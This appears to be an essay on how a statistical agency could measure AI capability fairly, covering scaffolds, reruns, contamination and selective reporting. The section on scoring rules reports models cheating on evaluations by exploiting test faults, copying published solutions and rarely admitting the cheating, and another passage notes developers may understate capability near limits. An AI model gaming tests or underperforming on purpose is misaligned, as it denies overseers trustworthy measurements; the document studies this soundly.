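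In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) values loss as a research tool but objects that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Faisal (2026) reports the key figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

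The example is convincing, though the size of the gap depends on the benchmarks. In Epoch AI's public data from 2025, GPT-4o scores about 129 and o3 about 144, a difference of 15 points instead of 22. Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token.

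Kaplan also warns that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. Developers usually want to appear more capable, but one approaching a limit wants to appear less capable, much as a company filing a tax return wants to appear less profitable. The same statistic might need a downward correction when developers use it for marketing and an upward one when regulators use it to set limits.

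Kaplan would keep loss but add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company allocates computing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

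### One number or several

Many people doubt that any single number can describe AI capability, because models are much better at some tasks than at others. Epoch AI's data support this doubt. Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning and OpenAI's o3-mini on its medium setting both scored 138.6 on the index, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40% on the mock mathematics contest and o3-mini scored 64%. The index would not help anyone choose between them for mathematical work.

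Statistical agencies face the same problem and publish components beside totals. GDP releases list consumption, investment and trade separately, so a reader who cares only about housing can ignore the rest. An AI indicator could show software, mathematics, science and other skills under the headline figure, each with its own corrections. Separate corrections would also make the adjustments easier to check, because contamination may be severe in one component and negligible in another.

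GDP can weight its components by their prices, but no market sets the relative value of a point in mathematics and a point in coding. The weights in a capability index depend largely on which benchmarks people have built. For economic purposes, an agency could instead weight capabilities by spending on each type of use. Safety has no equivalent weights, and a model's poor coding does not make its dangerous skill in biology any safer.

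## Putting scores on common test conditions

Developers test their models in different ways, so an agency that has chosen what to measure would still need to make their scores comparable. It would pick one set of test conditions and estimate what each model would have scored under them, much as BEA replaces each firm's tax depreciation with depreciation based on uniform asset lives. The size of the correction depends on which conditions differed, because some barely affect a score and others can determine it.

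### Prompts, scaffolds and budgets

The wording of the prompt now matters little on simple benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark, has only 198 questions. Epoch AI gave them to gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with several prompts and levels of output randomness. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with the same prompt and randomness setting varied about as much. Some models are exceptions. GLM-5.2, for example, lost 5–10% on mathematics when CAISI left out the developer's prompt.

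Scaffolds matter more. On SWE-Bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Newer models seem less sensitive. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 software tasks, running each model in three scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

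These gaps look small partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. Kimi K3 scored 96.0% in its worst scaffold and 97.7% in its best, which increased its odds of solving a task by 77%. Inkling's rise from 84.1% to 91.6% doubled its odds. On CAISI's scale, the difference would be about 100 points for Kimi K3 and 125 for Inkling, although Kimi K3's comes from only about 11 tasks.

Small tests can make scaffolds look more important than they are. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared scaffolds on just 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points, or four tasks. But another model's score rose from 73% to 87%, or two tasks, when the researchers repeated its test without changing anything.

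The effect of the computing budget depends on whether the model runs out of it. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 of the 642 tasks. It had already produced a working solution on 65 of those, so more time could have added at most two points to its score of 94.9%. Money seems to matter much more on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. IntuitionLabs (2026) cites scores of 37.6% at $2.20 per task and 54% at $30. But the more expensive system also refined its answers in a loop, so the budget was not the only difference.

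Scores for open-weight models also depend on which company hosts them. Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA-Diamond varied between hosts for every model it tried. Some hosts cut answers off early, and one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. An agency that retests a model on a faulty host could mistake the host's errors for exaggeration by the developer.

### Counting the best of several attempts

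If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.4 and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

The formula applies to a single task. Most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and extra attempts help only on tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. On each of the three benchmarks below, the model averages 40% on a single attempt:

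| Tasks in the benchmark | One attempt | Any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model solves every task 40% of the time | 40% | 92% |
| Model solves half the tasks 70% of the time, the other half 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Model always solves 40% of the tasks and never the rest | 40% | 40% |

Real benchmarks lie in between. In Dan and colleagues' comparison of scaffolds, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, while differences between models explained less than 3%. Applying the formula to a benchmark's average would therefore overstate the effect of extra attempts.

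Converting in the other direction is even harder. A published best-of-five score of 70% is consistent with any single-attempt average from 21% to 70%. To narrow that range, an agency needs the result of every attempt on every task, and with those data it can calculate the single-attempt score directly, without the formula.

### From reruns to a correction

An agency could convert scores in four steps:

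1. Record the conditions behind each published score.
2. Rerun a random sample of the scores under one protocol.
3. Estimate the average gap between each developer's scores and the reruns.
4. Apply that gap to the scores that nobody can rerun.

**Recording the conditions** is difficult because developers often don't publish them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles a database of about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the developers' entries included none of these settings and the testers' entries included 17% of them. Some of the missing details may be in the original reports but not in the database.

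Even comparisons within a single report can mix test conditions. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. The developers reran the rival models under one setup in only 8 of these reports, while in 22 they copied at least some of the rivals' scores from other reports.

Most reruns would have to be new, since Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. But an agency would have some existing results to start from. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) draws on a leaderboard whose independent operator has tested 548 model configurations with the same software.

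Reruns also need not cover every task. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) simulated running SWE-Bench Verified with each new task chosen to match the model's estimated ability. After 25 tasks, the estimate was within 3.2 percentage points of the full result on average. That is accurate enough to detect a large gap, but detecting a gap of one or two points would require many more tasks or many reruns.

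**The average gap** between reported scores and the agency's reruns should be measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rather than percentage points, because five points mean more near 100% than near 50%. Suppose a developer reports scores of 80%, 70% and 60%, and the agency's reruns give 75%, 65% and 52%. The log-odds fall by 0.29, 0.23 and 0.33, or 0.28 on average. Subtracting 0.28 from the log-odds of two other scores turns 90% into 87% and 50% into 43%. A flat deduction of six points, the average gap in percentage points, would take too much off the 90% and too little off the 50%.

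Three reruns are weak evidence about a developer. A statistician would pull an estimate based on them towards the average of all developers, and pull it less as more reruns came in. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), propose mixed models for benchmark scores that can make this adjustment and give a margin of error.

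**Scores that nobody can rerun** are common because developers withdraw old models. When METR (2026) updated its time-horizon tests in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some of the oldest would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

To correct such scores, the agency must assume that they have the same gap, on average, as the scores it did rerun from the same developer. This could easily be wrong, since a developer may have tested its withdrawn models under looser rules than its current ones. Developers may also take more care with certain benchmarks if they know in advance that the agency will check them, so the agency should draw its sample after they publish their scores.

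Even when the assumption holds, a single model's corrected score can be wrong by several points. Bulut hid known results and predicted them from the same model's results in other scaffolds and the same scaffold's results with other models. The predictions were off by an average of 7.4 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done in a computer terminal. Averaging the model's other results was about as accurate. These errors tend to cancel in an average over many models, but they are larger than many of the gaps between adjacent models on a leaderboard.

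Besides missing unpublished results, reruns leave contamination in place, since a model that has seen the questions has an advantage under any protocol.

### How large the gaps are

On GPQA-Diamond the gaps are small. Epoch AI compared the reported scores of eight leading models from 2023 to 2025, one per developer, with its own runs:

| Model | Reported | Epoch AI's run | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
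| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. The average gap is +0.7 points. It rises to +1.1 without Mistral Large, whose "reported" score came from an outside tester that Mistral endorsed.

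The test could hardly have detected gaps of this size. For a score of 75% on 198 questions, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 198) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and a developer and Epoch AI use the same questions, so much of it should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. A comparison question by question could therefore find smaller gaps, but it would need the developer's individual answers.

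*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) found a larger gap. Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, matched 194 pairs of developer-reported and independent scores across 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6), with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. The project's methods page, SPAR's *How We Built This*, also gives a gap of 0.2 points for one example pair and describes it as typical of the average, which is inconsistent with an average of 5.0.

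The estimate of 5.0 is uncertain. Donahue used a language model to help decide which results were comparable, and an audit of the project's methods lists 27 problems, including a biased selection of model variants in the pairs. But the estimate does not contradict Epoch AI's finding. GPQA-Diamond is a simple multiple-choice test that leaves testers few decisions, so other benchmarks may well have larger gaps. An agency that took five points off every score would probably overcorrect GPQA-Diamond.

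A small average can also hide large disagreements about individual models. Reuel and colleagues found that where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. These differences can go in either direction, so they indicate how unreliable a single score is, not how much developers exaggerate.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

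Scoring rules can be wrong in ways that affect every model. Dan and colleagues had to repair or remove 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used software benchmark. Many of these tasks had automatic tests that checked for something missing from the instructions, so a correct solution could fail. Rerunning such a benchmark under common conditions would reproduce the error.

Cheating is a harder problem, because testers have to decide how to interpret a result that a model got by breaking the rules. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR says a model cheats when it improves its results by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids.

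The estimated length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

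METR considers none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of competing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared.

Each treatment depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Discarding the runs assumes that they resemble the remaining ones, which is doubtful here because discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

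Closing the loophole and rerunning the test gives a better answer than counting all the affected tasks as successes or all as failures. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. Once they blocked access to the source, the model solved only 237 of them again.

An agency would also need to define cheating, and official bodies have chosen different definitions. Hamin and Edelman, who work at CAISI, say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, making the result invalid. NIST adds that cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood the rules. It also points out that loopholes disadvantage models that follow instructions.

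The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones. Its July 2026 report, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found that every model AISI had checked in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* says that AISI checked five models and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs. Hamin and Edelman counted only successes and found much lower rates, from 0.1% for one form of cheating on SWE-Bench Verified to 4.8% on an internal cybersecurity benchmark. Both sets of figures are lower bounds, and they cover different models and tasks, so they cannot be compared directly.

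Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable check. When AISI asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews the records of its published tests by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, successful cheating has not inflated those results. An agency would need full records to do the same, and it has them for its own reruns but usually not for a developer's tests. It should publish the share of runs with cheating. If the treatment of those runs affects the estimate as much as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, it should also publish the estimate under each treatment.

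### A standard series and a best-effort series

Developers could reasonably object that a common protocol underrates models built to work with different software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14–16 points higher on SWE-Bench Verified with its developer xAI's scaffold than with a public one. The best scaffold for one model can also work poorly for another. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with a scaffold from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with it, compared with 38–39% with two others.

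Across a whole leaderboard, such mismatches matter less than differences between models. Bulut looked at the parts of two leaderboards where several models had run in several scaffolds. The model accounted for 81–91% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 5–14% and the pairing of model and scaffold for 4–5%. But these leaderboards include old and weak models, which raises the model's share. Among the few strongest models, a pairing effect of a few points could change their ranking.

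A common scaffold is also more reliable on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across scaffolds. On its scale, agreement was 0.85 on a benchmark for reproducing scientific results but only 0.15 on one for using websites, though the second figure is very imprecise. Where agreement is low, the agency should test each model in several scaffolds and average the results.

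The agency can best answer the developers' objection by publishing two series. In the standard series, every model would get the same scaffold, budget and number of attempts. In the best-effort series, developers could supply their own scaffold and prompts, and the agency would run them within a fixed budget. Both series would use the same rules on cheating and counting attempts. Otherwise, a developer could raise its best-effort score by allowing more attempts. If a model's two scores differed widely, buyers would know that they might not get the advertised performance without the developer's own software.

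The agency would have to update the standard scaffold from time to time, and should test the same models on both the old and new versions when it does. METR did this with five models when it changed its testing software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. Without the overlap, METR could have mistaken that difference for a change in the models.

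## Removing the effect of contamination

Suppose an agency reruns a model under its standard conditions and gets a score of 88%. Some of the correct answers may come from questions the model saw during training, and the agency can't tell which from the rerun. To remove the effect of those questions, the agency has to estimate what the model would have scored on questions it had never seen.

### Copies, near-equivalents and practice

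The clearest case is an **exact copy**, where the training data contain a test question word for word, often with its answer. A **near-equivalent** has different wording but the same solution. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls this a semantic duplicate, and counts a training item as one if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question.

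**Practice** means training on the kind of task a benchmark tests, without any test question or close copy in the data, so it is not contamination. A developer might train a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions because popular benchmarks use that format. Or it might choose training text that resembles benchmark tasks, as in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), where the researchers scored documents with a classifier and kept the top 10% of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that such practice is not malpractice.

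The agency should always remove gains from exact copies of test questions, because memorised answers are of no use outside the test. Gains from near-equivalent questions are harder to judge, because a model that has practised on one sorting problem may have learned to sort, which is a real skill. The best evidence is whether the gain carries over to other benchmarks of the same skill. If it doesn't, the agency should remove it.

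Adjusted scores should normally include gains from practice, because someone who buys a model for its mathematics benefits from the practice it has had. But sometimes a model has only got better at the format of the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared newer and older models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, allowing for differences in training compute. The newer models led by about 7 points when the prompt listed the options, but by less than 1 point when the prompt left them out and the testers took whichever answer the model rated most likely. So the newer models were better at multiple choice, but there was little sign that they knew more. An agency using MMLU to measure knowledge should remove that gain.

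### What developers' filters miss

Many questions are public before they enter a benchmark. Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 38% of them reuse questions from existing benchmarks or exams. Developers try to filter such questions out of their training data. Most published filters mainly detect matching text, but some developers search more thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

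Spiesberger and colleagues tested such filters on the public training data of Olmo 3. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the earlier text. Software picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged whether they were equivalent. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one near-equivalent, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The best single filter removed only 6.5% of the matches on CodeForces. All the filters together removed 11% of the matches on CodeForces and 0.6% on MBPP.

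The search also turned up exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or near-equivalents of one half, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

| Benchmark and training | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
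|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning), no extra training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, near-equivalents | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP (coding), no extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, near-equivalents | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, training on half the questions raised scores on the other half as much as on the trained half, but had no effect on the related benchmark. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, but the evidence is weak because the related benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing on it. On MBPP, training on near-equivalents of the questions raised the score on the related benchmark by 12 points, which looks more like real learning. On ZebraLogic, training on near-equivalents gave almost no benefit, and one version lowered the score.

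The researchers then mixed near-equivalents of MuSR questions into ordinary training data at the rate they had estimated for MBPP, about 4 in 10,000 for each test question. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained on clean data. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the clean version got worse during training. The results are too mixed to support the paper's sweeping title, but they are a good reason not to rely on developers' filters.

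### Writing a matching test

An agency that cannot see the training data can write new questions and check whether the model does worse on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, by creating a new test of 1,205 problems called GSM1k (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and, without using language models, wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the answers differed. Finally, it dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

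Two checks compared the new test, GSM1k, with GSM8K. People who tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new test was probably no harder.

The models with the largest drops scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Those models are now obsolete and GSM8K is too easy for current ones, but the method still works for other benchmarks.

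### Calculating the correction

A model may score lower on the new test only because the questions are harder. To allow for this, the agency also tests reference models that it believes are uncontaminated.

| | Public test | New test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under examination | 88 | 76 | 12 |
| Clean reference models | 80 | 75 | 5 |

The reference models have seen neither test, so their 5-point drop measures the difference in difficulty. The other 7 points of the model's drop are the estimated contamination, and its adjusted score is 88 − 7 = 81. Equivalently,

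adjusted score = model's new score + (references' public score − references' new score) = 76 + (80 − 75) = 81.

If the reference models are contaminated too, their public score is too high, and the agency mistakes some of the effect of their contamination for difficulty.

| Contamination in the references' score of 80 | Difference in difficulty | Contamination in the model | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
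| None | 5 | 7 | 81 |
| 2 points | 3 | 9 | 79 |
| 5 points | 0 | 12 | 76 |

Each point of hidden contamination in the reference models makes the adjusted score one point too high. Clean reference models are hard to find, because almost every recent model was trained on text collected after the popular benchmarks appeared. For GSM1k, the researchers used only GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on data older than GSM8K but are far weaker than the models under test.

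When the references are weak, the result also depends on the method of calculation. If they score 50 and 45, the formula above still gives 81, but a calculation in log-odds gives about 79.5, because it treats a five-point difference as smaller near 50% than near 80%. With references at 80 and 75, the log-odds calculation also gives 81.

The correction also combines the sampling errors of four scores. With 1,000 questions in each test and one reference model, the 7-point estimate has a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way. With 198 questions, as in GPQA-Diamond, the margin is about 11 points, so the agency could not tell whether there was any contamination. Comparing models question by question and using more reference models would narrow these margins somewhat.

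Even a precise comparison can miss near-equivalents. In the MuSR experiment, exact copies raised the score by more than 20 points, but the scores on the two halves ended up less than 1 point apart. A comparison with a new test that closely resembled MuSR would therefore have shown almost no contamination.

### Using many reference models

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, extended this calculation to models of any strength. Their method has five steps:

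1. Choose a second test and about 20 reference models, and run every reference model on both tests.
2. Sort the scores on each test, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on upwards, and draw a smooth curve through the pairs.
3. Use the curve to convert the suspect model's score on the second test into an expected score on the public one.
4. Subtract the expected score from the actual score.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with random selections of questions and reference models to get a margin of error.

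In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the second test. Reference models with that score would score 37% on the public test, but this model scores 72%, so the estimated effect of contamination is 35 points.

The choice of second test determines which kind of contamination the method can find. Rewording the public questions detects memorisation of their exact text. Writing new questions of the same type, as GSM1k does, also detects memorisation of the problems themselves. Using an established benchmark for the same skill detects gains limited to one benchmark, including those that GSM1k's approach would miss.

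To check the method, the researchers deliberately contaminated 61 small models. ConStat detected 98% of these models when it used new questions of the same type, while the best of five other methods detected 71%. Its estimates also closely followed the true effect, which the researchers measured as the difference between scores on the half of a benchmark they had trained on and scores on the other half. If training raised scores on both halves, as it did on MuSR, that difference would also understate the effect.

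Using a different benchmark as the second test can greatly overstate the effect of contamination. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 59% on GSM8K. ConStat estimated the excess at 39 points when it used MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, as the second test. On GSM1k, the model's score dropped by only 6 points. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format explains much of the excess, because GSM8K lets a model write out its working and their version of MathQA did not. An agency that subtracted all 39 points would have given Phi-2 a score of 20%, even though the model solved over half of the new GSM1k problems.

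The researchers also checked each reference model against the others. They removed one Mistral model but kept two Llama models that were probably contaminated. Keeping them makes the method less likely to flag a clean model as contaminated, but it also makes the corrections too small. The researchers reasonably argue that relative scores are enough for choosing between models, but a measure of progress must also account for contamination that all models share. If contamination rose by three points in every model, including the references, ConStat would detect none of the increase, and the average score would still rise by three points.

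### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model more practice instead of estimating how much each had already had. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

Their study covered 56 models. For the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions, about 100,000 for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. This shrank both gaps to half a point. As a check, they trained only some of the older models on the practice questions, which created gaps of 9 and 22 points. Training all the older models on them closed these gaps.

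This adjustment reduces the improvement since November 2023 in model performance at a given amount of compute to about a sixth of its original size. The unadjusted gains still have value, since people can use a model already trained for a task without training it further.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) repeated the exercise with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The extra training raised the average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings. The exercise required 1,464 separately trained models. None had more than 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

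The choice of practice questions also affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that a small model's score on one mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the practice data. Their alternative first trains the model on a single question with a known answer. The model then answers the benchmark's questions many times, and further training rewards it for agreeing with its most common answer. Changing the starting question moved the score by less than 1%.

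They applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and several versions that other researchers had trained to reason better. Those versions had led the original by an average of 27 points, but afterwards the lead almost disappeared. A version trained on answers from DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model, kept its advantage, which suggests that it had learned more than the format.

Equal preparation measures what a model could do after further training, so it is useful for studying whether training methods have improved. It is unsuitable for price and output statistics, which should measure the performance of the product people buy. It also does not remove memorised answers. An agency can train a model only if it has the model's weights or the developer's help.

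### Using only questions newer than the model

A model cannot have memorised a question that nobody had written when its training ended. The agency could therefore keep only the questions published after that date. To compare several models, it should use only questions published after the last of them finished training, so that all the models are tested on the same questions.

The agency can also use this method to find clean references. It would treat older questions as the public test and newer ones as the new test, and use models that predate both as references. In the example above, 88 and 80 would be scores on the older questions, and 76 and 75 scores on the newer ones.

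The main limitation is the small number of questions. The yearly sets that Wang and Heckel used from AIME, an American mathematics contest often used as a benchmark, have only 30 questions each, so a score of 80% on one set has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The agency also has to trust the developer's date for the end of training, including the later stages. A new question may also closely resemble an old one. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that their makers keep updating, or that draw questions at random from a growing pool, but they describe these only as harder to duplicate.

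### When the check itself is faulty

In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe how their own checks of five safety benchmarks went wrong. They changed the wording or format of questions and measured the effect on two small models' scores. In one case, the changes to the answer labels never reached the program that scored the models, so the "changed" questions were identical to the originals. In another, the software could read only 44% of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. While repairing an earlier error, the team introduced another that reduced some of the measured effects to exactly zero.

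Li and colleagues did not study contamination and do not claim that their findings apply to other kinds of audit. But a contamination check that rewords questions could fail in the same ways. If the new wording never reached the model, the check would find no contamination in any model. If the software could not read 10% of the answers to reworded questions, an uncontaminated model's score would fall from 80% to about 72%, and the agency might report 8 points of contamination that did not exist. Reference models would correct for this only if the software failed to read the same share of their answers.

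None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six of the team's quality checks, but none could have, because two of the checks were only proposals. The examples of specific errors are therefore more informative than the overall result. An agency can guard against such errors by first testing its method on a clean model and on one it has contaminated by a known amount, as Dekoninck and colleagues did. If the method gets either wrong, the agency should not use it to correct scores.

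### The end of SWE-Bench Verified as a frontier measure

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks. Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked for features that were not part of the task. A model that failed all the faulty tasks and solved every other task would score about 84%.

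OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original programmers' solution, or details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so another model checked that it had not revealed them.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't show how many points they gained. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one it used memorized information about later changes to the software. If it solved all 31 that way, those tasks added about 6 points to its score. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so an error of that size could hide half a year of progress or create the appearance of it.

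The faulty tests push scores down while contamination pushes them up, so subtracting 6 points would not have repaired the benchmark. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer signs of contamination. The best scores on the new benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports, and did not name a replacement.

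### Correcting a benchmark or dropping it

An agency that has written a good matching test may not need to correct scores on the old one. The model's score of 76 on the new test is already free of contamination, and the adjusted score of 81 only converts it to the old test's scale. The agency should normally use the new test for any model it can still run, provided it can keep the questions secret.

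Correction is more useful for past results, especially on anchor benchmarks, because dropping an anchor benchmark would weaken the link between early and recent models on a capability scale. For withdrawn models that were never run on the new test, the agency would have to use an average correction from similar models. That average can be badly wrong for a single model. In the GSM1k study, for example, Mistral Large showed no sign of contamination, although the rest of its family did.

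A correction is worth making when the benchmark's scoring is sound, the references are clean and roughly as strong as the model, and the margin of error is smaller than the differences readers care about. SWE-Bench Verified doesn't meet these conditions for the leading models. Its tests are faulty, and models from three leading developers have memorised some of the solutions, so clean references of similar strength would be hard to find. It can still roughly rank older models whose scores are tens of points apart. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page takes a reasonable approach by labelling the benchmark "Flawed" while still listing results, using the 484 tasks that Epoch AI has validated on its own systems.

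## Estimating what developers leave out

An agency can rerun a test or correct a published score for contamination, but developers run many tests whose results they never publish. *GardenBench* (2026), which introduces a small daily benchmark, describes evaluation as largely a "closed-door practice" in which developers often publish results selectively. To estimate how the missing results affect a statistic, the agency first has to know what kind of results they are.

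### Benchmarks, variants, runs and whole models

A developer may test a model on twenty benchmarks and report twelve. Comparing release reports reveals some omissions. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) pooled the benchmark tables from five release reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least two. A developer that leaves out a benchmark on such a list may have scored badly on it or never run it. The list would also miss any benchmark that all the developers leave out.

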